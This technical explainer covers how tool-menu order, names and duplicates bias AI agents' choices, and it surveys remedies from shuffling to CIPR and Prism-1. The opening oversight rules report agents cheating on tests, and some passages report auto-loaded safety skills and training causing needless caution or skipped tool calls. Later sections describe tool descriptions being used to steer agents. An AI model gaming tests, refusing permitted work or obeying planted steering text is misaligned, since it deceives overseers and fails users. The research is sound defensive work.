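1. Block forbidden results as well as forbidden tools. Agents that couldn't edit tests still found other ways to cheat, so the overseer should check what the remaining tools can do in combination.

2. Keep a safe way to do the task wherever possible. Models acted unsafely much more often in scenarios without one. If none exists, the menu should include a way to ask or stop that leads to a real response.

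3. Say when to use the exit. In one of the tests by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt told it to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. It cheated 1% of the time when the prompt also told it to stop and explain any faulty tests.

4. Have the program load important safety instructions. *OpenSkillRisk* tested a skill that warns agents about risky skills. When the agent could choose whether to load it, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of risky actions barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.0%. When the program loaded it first, the rate fell to 22.4%. The overseer should also test harmless tasks, because loading the skill automatically raised unnecessary caution from 1.9% to 22.5% on average across four models.

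5. Send reports to someone who can fix the problem. When agents in the study by Gomez reported a fault, they were right 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for concerns that a monitor found in their visible reasoning and code comments. Reports also revealed faults that monitoring had missed.

6. Vary the exit's position and wording during testing, and count duplicate options as one choice. This rule rests partly on inference, since the direct evidence comes from chats, ordinary tools and models that score a list in one pass.

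7. Record safe choices, unsafe choices and failures separately, along with the full menu and anything the filter removed. If a new menu reduces harm only by increasing failures, the agent hasn't become better at choosing safely.

8. Repeat the test for each model. The same reporting tool eliminated cheating in one model and increased it in another, so an average across models can't show whether a menu is safe for a particular agent.

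## Making choices less dependent on the menu

A developer who can't control every menu can still make the agent's choices depend less on how the menu presents its options. Some remedies change only the program around the model, so they don't require access to the model's weights. Others retrain the model or change how it processes a list.

### Shuffling, voting and sorting

Shuffling the tools before each request keeps any tool from benefiting from a fixed place in the list. Suppose the calendar agent calls `delete_event` 60% of the time when it comes before `ask_user` and 30% of the time when it comes after. With shuffling, the agent deletes the event 45% of the time, whatever order the developer wrote. Shuffling is fairer to competing weather services, because each gets the better slot equally often. It does little for a user with a job interview on Friday, because whether the agent deletes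 the interview still depends on the order, which is now random.

Shuffling doesn't affect preferences for particular names or descriptions. It also discards any useful information in the original order, such as when each tool is listed before the tools that need its output. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that audits and incident replays assume that the same request gets the same decision, so a developer who shuffles should save the order used each time.

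Another way to reduce the effect of order is to run the same request with the tools listed in several orders and take the most common choice. If the vote covers every order, the result can't depend on the starting order, except in how ties are broken. But this takes 24 runs for four tools and 120 for five. Using only the rotations of one list takes as many runs as there are tools, but the result can still depend on the starting order. For example, the rotations of ABC are ABC, BCA and CAB, while those of ACB are ACB, CBA and BAC, so the two votes share no orders.

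Teng and colleagues tested rotation on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. They fine-tuned both to choose from a lettered list in one pass, without written reasoning. Shuffling the list once changed about 7% of the models' answers. Averaging each option's log-probability over all rotations of the list cut this to between 2% and 3%, but required one pass per option.

Sorting the options alphabetically takes much less computation and gives the model the same menu however the list was shuffled. But position still affects the model's choices. When Teng and colleagues sorted from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7% to 9% of answers changed, with no loss of accuracy to suggest that either order was better. Sorting by name also means that renaming a tool can change its position. If a developer renames `update_event` to `change_event`, the tool moves from last place on the sorted calendar menu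 to second.

### Filtering first, then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues separate finding the tools that can handle a request from choosing one of them, two jobs that a model usually does together. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the suitable tools. The program then picks one of these at random, with equal probability, and the main agent receives only that tool. The table shows how this changes GPT-4.1 mini's scores for distance from uniform choice.

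| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool bias | 0.338 | 0.108 |
| Position bias | 0.422 | 0.079 |
| Combined | 0.380 | 0.094 |

Picking uniformly at random among five tools would still give a score of about 0.04 over 500 choices, so the remaining bias is somewhat smaller than it looks. One weather tool stayed underused, possibly because GPT-4.1 mini had trouble calling it correctly even when no other tool was available.

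A separate test measured the filter's accuracy on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable, but it was less reliable at keeping every suitable tool.

| Suitable tools among the eight | Suitable tools kept | Requests with exactly the right list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 53.5% |

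When two tools were suitable, the filter kept only one of them on 137 of the 300 requests. In those cases, the filter had in effect determined the provider before the random draw. If the filter tends to drop the same tool each time, the choice is still biased, but the bias arises at an earlier step.

This method requires an extra model call and ignores differences in speed and reliability between tools. It also suits only interchangeable tools. For "Clear my Friday afternoon", a filter could reasonably keep `delete_event`, `update_event` and `ask_user`, and choosing among them at random would delete the events a third of the time.

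### Neutral names

A program can also hide tool and argument names so that familiar or misleading ones never reach the model. The adapter that Tajdini and colleagues use replaces each tool's name with an identifier such as `function_01` and each argument's name with one such as `arg_01`. It leaves the descriptions unchanged and translates the agent's call back into the real names before anything runs.

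Giving tools neutral names helps when a familiar name points to the wrong tool. In one set of tests, researchers added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the usual tool to the menu, left the familiar name on the worse tool, and asked for the cheaper or faster option. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with ToolRL, a method that rewards correct tool calls. With the better tool listed first, neutral names raised the model's accuracy from 29.6% to 59.7%. With the worse tool first, accuracy with neutral names was only 32.4%, because the model relied partly on position when the names were hidden.

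Neutral names also remove useful information. They lowered the same model's accuracy on unchanged menus from 73.3% to 70.7%. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, also trained with ToolRL, lost almost no accuracy on unchanged menus but did worse in all three groups of changed menus. Neutral names work best for a model that has trained with them.

### How ordinary training permits shortcuts

On a fixed menu, ordinary training rewards an agent equally for reading the descriptions and for recognising a familiar name or position.

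Varying the menus during training discourages shortcuts that fail on some of them, but the agent can still learn one that works on all of them. For example, if the developer adds a similar but worse tool to each menu and always puts it last, the agent can earn full reward by preferring earlier tools. The usual training objective also scores each menu separately, so it doesn't compare the agent's choices on two equivalent menus.

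### Comparing choices across menus

Tajdini and colleagues propose a method that adds this comparison, called Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR). A developer who rewrites a menu knows which new entry corresponds to which old one, so the training program can penalise the agent for treating matching entries differently.

1. Replace the names of all tools and arguments with neutral ones, in the menu, the request, any earlier turns and the correct answer. This is the canonical menu.
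2. Give every tool a degraded twin. For `update_event`, this might be a copy marked as deprecated or one without the argument for the new time.
3. Give all the tools in this longer list new neutral names, so that `function_02` might become `function_42` and its twin `function_73`.
4. Shuffle the tools and the arguments within each tool.
5. Train the agent on both menus, rewarding correct calls and penalising differences between its two sets of choices.

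The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here a stands for an action, which can be any listed tool or a reply without a tool call. The method applies this measure in two ways. The *rescoring* term keeps the agent's written response fixed and changes only the tool names:

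KL_rescore = (1/n) Σ_t D(π(· | x̃, ỹ_<t) ‖ π(· | x, y_<t))

In this formula, x is the canonical prompt and y is a response containing n decisions, each a choice to call a tool or reply. The program renames the tools throughout both to get x̃ and ỹ. Here π(· | x, y_<t) is the distribution over actions at decision t, given the prompt and everything written before that decision. Since only the names differ, the same reasoning should lead to the same choice. This term needs no newly generated text.

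A fixed response would be unsuitable for the menu with twins, because the agent has new options to reason about. The *rollout* term therefore generates G separate responses to each menu and compares the averages:

KL_rollout = D((1/G) Σ_g π̄(· | x′, y′_g) ‖ (1/G) Σ_g π̄(· | x, y_g))

Here x′ is the prompt with the full rewritten menu, y′_g is one response to it, and π̄ averages the action distribution over the decisions in a response. The researchers used four responses per menu. The complete training objective, averaged over prompts, is

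loss = task loss + λ₁ KL_rescore + λ₂ KL_rollout

with λ₁ and λ₂ setting the weight of each penalty. Training treats the choices on the canonical menu as fixed when it computes the penalties, so they pull the choices on the rewritten menu towards the canonical ones and not the other way round.

The penalty is much larger for choosing a twin than for a small shift between ordinary tools. Suppose the calendar agent deletes with probability 0.45 and asks with probability 0.27 on the canonical menu. If a rewrite changes both to 0.36, the divergence is 0.36 ln(0.36/0.45) + 0.36 ln(0.36/0.27), or about 0.02. If the same 0.09 instead moves from deletion to its degraded twin, the divergence is about 2.2. The twin isn't on the canonical menu, so its probability there is zero. The method replaces that zero with a tiny constant (10⁻¹² in this calculation) to keep the logarithm finite.

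### Where the improvement came from

The main test used 2,501 function-calling tasks and thirteen kinds of change that training had not included. The changes fall into three groups. One has typos in the request or distractor tools. In the other two, a costlier or slower equivalent tool has the familiar name. The request asks for the cheaper or faster tool in one of these two groups but states no preference in the other. The table shows accuracy on unchanged menus and mean accuracy across the three groups.

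| | Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | Qwen2.5-3B, changed | Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged | Qwen3.5-4B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL, original names | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| ToolRL, neutral names at test time | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| Training on varied menus | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Varied menus and both KL terms | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

On the smaller model, CIPR raised mean accuracy under changed menus from 40.6% to 56.1%. Neutral names account for more than half of this gain, and training on varied menus accounts for most of the rest. This split is approximate because, in the cost and latency groups, the tests with neutral names average two tool orders while those with original names use only one. The two KL terms added 1.9 points on the smaller model and 1.0 on the newer one. Their benefit is uncertain because Tajdini and colleagues trained each configuration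 once, and the confidence intervals cover the choice of tasks but not variation between training runs.

Nearly all of the smaller model's improvement came from the cost and latency tests. With typos and distractors, its accuracy rose only from 71.6% to 72.2%. The method mainly trained the model to detect a real difference in a description despite an unfamiliar name. That is useful, but it is a different skill from ignoring a harmless rewrite.

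The choice of training menus mattered more than the KL terms. In further runs, the researchers varied the menus and tested Qwen2.5-3B on the requests for a cheaper or faster tool. All the rows use neutral names.

| Training menus | Better tool first | Worse tool first |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (ToolRL) | 59.7% | 32.4% |
| One similar tool added, no shuffling | 70.8% | 16.5% |
| Shuffled, no twins | 36.3% | 59.9% |
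| Twins and shuffling | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| Twins and shuffling, without the KL terms | 56.7% | 46.7% |

Adding one similar tool without shuffling taught the model to rely on position, even though its training included both KL terms. Its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 16.5% when the worse tool came first. Shuffling without adding similar tools reversed the preference instead of removing it. Doing both reduced the accuracy difference between the two orders to 14 points with the KL terms and 10 without them. The KL terms helped only when the better tool came first, so these results don't suggest that they reduced the position effect.

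### Renamed actions in a web shop

In a second experiment, Tajdini and colleagues tested AgentLM-7B, an agent trained to imitate records of successful tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it has two actions, `search` and `click`. When they renamed these `find` and `press`, which mean nearly the same thing, the agent's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. Putting the neutral-name adapter in front of the same model brought the score back to 75.7 without any further training.

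The researchers then trained the model to match its own earlier behaviour under neutral names, using only the rescoring term. It scored 81.0 with the adapter and 76.0 when it received `find` and `press` directly. Swapping the names, so that `search` clicked and `click` searched, reduced the score to zero both before and after training. The method keeps the adapter after training because the trained agent was robust to unfamiliar names but not to misleading ones.

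### What consistency training leaves unsolved

The KL terms don't cover a tool's arguments, so argument errors hardly changed. The developer must also know which actions are equivalent, which is easy for a list of renamed tools but harder for something like edits to a program. The largest model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters.

Treating a reply without a tool call as one more action creates another problem, because an agent can then make its choices on two menus agree by calling no tool on either. When the menu included more expensive or slower tools and the user stated no preference, CIPR made Qwen3.5-4B decline to call a tool on 388 more of 30,012 test items than ToolRL did. Many of these requests asked the model to describe the tools first, and it sometimes gave the description and stopped. An overseer who counted only harmful calls could mistake this for caution.

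CIPR's results are less favourable on longer tasks. On simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, the Qwen3.5-4B version trained with CIPR scored 57.3 with the ordinary menu and averaged about 56 with changed ones. The ToolRL version with its original names scored 66.7 and about 64. The CIPR version lost less when the menu changed, but it scored lower throughout. Training on varied menus without the KL terms gave a similar score of 58.1, so the KL terms probably didn't cause the lower scores. These estimates are imprecise, with margins of up to 11 points on ordinary menus, but they show why a developer shouldn't judge a method only by how little its score falls when the menu changes.

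### Hiding names and varying menus during training

Function masking hides names during training but needs no adapter afterwards. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced function and parameter names with random strings and changed the correct answers to match. They also randomised default values and moved them into the parameter descriptions. Because the random names carried no information, the model had to use the descriptions to learn what each function did.

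The benefit is clearest in two models that started from the same DeepSeek coding model and trained on the same 60,000 function-calling examples. The one trained without masking averaged 67.7 out of 100 for choosing the right function and arguments across several benchmarks, while the one trained with masking and some additional examples averaged 74.9. Masking a larger part of the training data slowed learning on the training task but improved results on a different benchmark.

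The additional examples address a side effect of training on function calls, which made models more likely to call something even when nothing on the menu suited the request. Lin and colleagues took 7,500 existing examples, removed the right function from the menu and changed the correct answer to an empty list. Adding more of these examples made a model better at declining but worse at calling functions. In their tests, the best balance came when these examples made up about 10% of the training data. Masking doesn't change the order of the menu, so a masked calendar agent that has learned to favour early entries could still favour them.

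*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that replaces the clean examples ToolRL normally uses with nearly 4,000 altered ones. The alterations include typos, paraphrases, distractor tools and misleading names or descriptions. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way was as accurate on clean tasks as the ordinary version. Misleading names and descriptions lowered its accuracy by 33 percentage points, compared with 45 for the ordinary version. Distractor tools, most of which shared the right tool's name, lowered the accuracy of both versions by about 14 points, so training on them brought no measurable benefit.

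The trained model also coped better with tools that failed on the first call, which its training had not included. These failures reduced its performance by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 before training. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence, because the model gave up less often after an error message. Persistence is useful, but it doesn't show that the model had become less sensitive to menus.

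A more direct test of transfer was to leave misleading names and descriptions out of training. The model then got 23.0% of the tasks with misleading names or descriptions right, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training and 30.3% when a training set of the same size included them. Only about a third of the gain carried over to a kind of change missing from training.

### Training on the worst order

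Randomly shuffling the options during training reduces a model's sensitivity to their order but doesn't eliminate it. In experiments by Teng and colleagues, one further shuffle still changed about 6% of answers after three passes through the training data with shuffled options, possibly because most random orders are easy for the model and it gets little practice on the ones that mislead it.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, look for the misleading orders on purpose. Their experiments concern worked examples in a prompt rather than tools. A second, smaller network proposes an order for the examples that will make the language model do badly. The language model then trains on that order, and the two networks take turns improving:

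min_θ max_φ (L(θ, φ) − βH(φ))

L is the language model's loss, and θ and φ are the parameters of the language model and the smaller network, respectively. H is an entropy term, weighted by β, that keeps the smaller network from settling on trivial answers. The smaller network estimates how much harder the task would become if each pair of examples swapped places and converts these estimates into a probable order. The developer discards the smaller network after training, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

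The table shows Llama3-8B's results on four kinds of task not included in training. The scores measure how closely each response matches a reference answer. For each item, the worst order is the one that gives the lowest score.

| Examples in the prompt | Worst order, ordinary training | Worst order, random shuffling | Worst order, PEARL | Average order, ordinary → PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 57.3 → 62.9 |
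| 3 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 46.9 | 57.8 → 63.1 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 31.8 | 39.6 | 59.7 → 63.1 |

PEARL improved worst-case performance by 14% to 29%, while shuffling barely changed it. With four examples, the worst order still scored more than 23 points below the average. A developer could apply the same idea to tools by using a second network to search for the menu order most likely to cause a wrong call, but these experiments don't show whether this would work as well for tools.

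### Models that ignore order

A developer can remove the effect of order completely by changing how the model processes the list. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives every option the same starting position, so the model has no information about which came first. It also stops the words in one option from drawing directly on those in another. Without this second change, the model couldn't tell a menu with the plans "keep interview" and "delete lunch" from one with "keep lunch" and "delete interview", because both have the same words in the same positions.

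A Set-LLM model gives the same response whatever the order of the options, and it can still draw on all of them. In practice this requires high numerical precision, because tiny rounding differences can add up. Converting a model to Set-LLM disrupts what it learned before, so it needs further training. On a set of science questions, an ordinary version of Gemma 2B averaged 56% accuracy over all orders but got 27% of questions right in every order. The Set-LLM version got 65% right in every order, with a single run per question. Egressy and Stühmer tested only multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to long tool descriptions.

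Prism-1 goes further by scoring each option without any information about the others. The model reads the request once, then reads each option in a separate block that starts at the same position. It judges whether that option is the correct answer, and the option's score is

s = log P(yes) − log P(no)

All the blocks go through the network in one pass, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because each score depends only on the request and one option, the order of the options doesn't affect the probabilities, and adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Teng and colleagues prove that any rule must have this form if it has both properties and gives every option a nonzero probability.

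They compared several methods on five collections of questions, including choices among customer requests, tools and parts of a web page. Each table cell gives the result for Gemma 4 12B first, then Qwen3-8B. "Steered" means that at least one of ten irrelevant options moved the answer from one original option to another when added to the menu.

| Method | Accuracy | Right before and after a shuffle | Steered by an added option |
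|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered list | 80.4%, 77.9% | 77.8%, 74.3% | 11.7%, 11.6% |
| Lettered list, averaged over rotations | 81.0%, 77.9% | 80.5%, 76.6% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Set-LLM (reimplemented) | 75.5%, 72.1% | 75.5%, 72.1% | 11.2%, 15.7% |
| Prism-1 | 79.5%, 78.0% | 79.5%, 78.0% | 0%, 0% |

The order of options does not affect Set-LLM, but an added option could steer it about as often as it steered a model choosing from an ordinary lettered list. In another test, the added option contained a note claiming that a particular wrong option was correct. The note redirected Set-LLM on 23% and 15% of questions but never redirected Prism-1. A tool provider could not use its own tool's description to send a Prism-1 agent to someone else's tool. It could still praise its own tool, because the description is used to score that tool.

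Separate scoring reduced accuracy less here than it did in Jev and Laya. Training probably explains part of the difference, since Prism-1 answered only about 30% of validation questions correctly without it. The menus were also short, with at most 20 options, and Kev-4B, another model that scores options separately, did much worse with 255 options.

Prism-1 was about 4 points less accurate than the lettered list on a benchmark whose questions had no counterpart in the training data. It also can't handle an option whose meaning depends on the others, such as "none of the above". An agent's `ask_user` tool is partly such an option, because asking is often the right choice when no other tool clearly is.

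### Why clones still matter

A model can ignore the order of a list and still respond to how many times an action appears on it. For example, an agent that picks entries at random is twice as likely to choose an action listed twice as one listed once.

Prism-1 has the same weakness. A copy of an option gets the same score as the original and lowers the probability of every other option by the same proportion, as Luce's rule predicts. The guarantee that protects Prism-1 from steering therefore also prevents it from handling copies correctly. Teng and colleagues recommend merging duplicates before the model scores the list, which works well if the developer can identify them from what the tools do. A similarity discount of the kind tested on Laya would break the guarantee, because it would make one option's weight depend on the others.

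Set-LLM could in principle learn to discount copies, since its response can draw on all the options, but its design doesn't guarantee it. CIPR doesn't teach this either, because its twins are deliberately worse than the originals. The right probability for a twin is therefore close to zero, whereas an exact copy should share the original's probability. A developer could extend the method by adding the probabilities of `delete_event` and its exact copies before computing the divergence. The agent would then face no penalty for choosing a copy, but it would face one if the copies made deletion more likely overall. None of these papers reports testing this.

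### Keeping the agent responsive

Stability alone doesn't make an agent useful, so training that penalizes an agent for changing its choices must also teach it to change them when the options really differ. CIPR does this with the task reward and the degraded twins, and Hammer does it with examples that have no suitable function. A developer should then test on new menus whether the agent keeps its choice when only the framing changes and reconsiders it when the options themselves change.

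| Change to a held-out menu | Desired response |
|---|---|
| New order, names or format | The same real choice |
| An exact copy of `delete_event` | The same total share for deletion |
| A cheaper equivalent under an unfamiliar name | A switch to the cheaper tool |
| A note in the description that deletion is now permanent | More questions to the user |
| No suitable tool | A refusal or a question |
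| A new tool for reporting faults | Reports when there is a fault, and otherwise no change |

The developer should test the agent on each task with both a harmless rewrite and a real change, then count the tasks on which it passes both tests. Separate averages don't give this number. If an agent keeps its choice after a harmless rewrite on 90% of tasks and switches correctly after a real change on 80%, it could pass both tests on anywhere from 70% to 80% of tasks. The combined count also gives a low score to an agent that never changes its choice or one that changes it after every edit.

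These tests should include at least one kind of menu change that the developer left out of training, such as splitting tools or moving a choice into an argument, rather than only new examples of familiar changes. The results from *AgentRobustBench* suggest that robustness transfers only partly between kinds of change. The tests should also include complete tasks, because the agent that was most robust in the customer-service conversations was not the one that served customers best.

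Almost all the tasks in the training studies have one correct answer, but menus influence agents most when two actions seem about equally good. To find out whether training has reduced the menu's influence on the calendar agent's choice between deleting and asking, a developer would have to test the agent on requests as ambiguous as "Clear my Friday afternoon" and compare how often it chooses each action before and after training.
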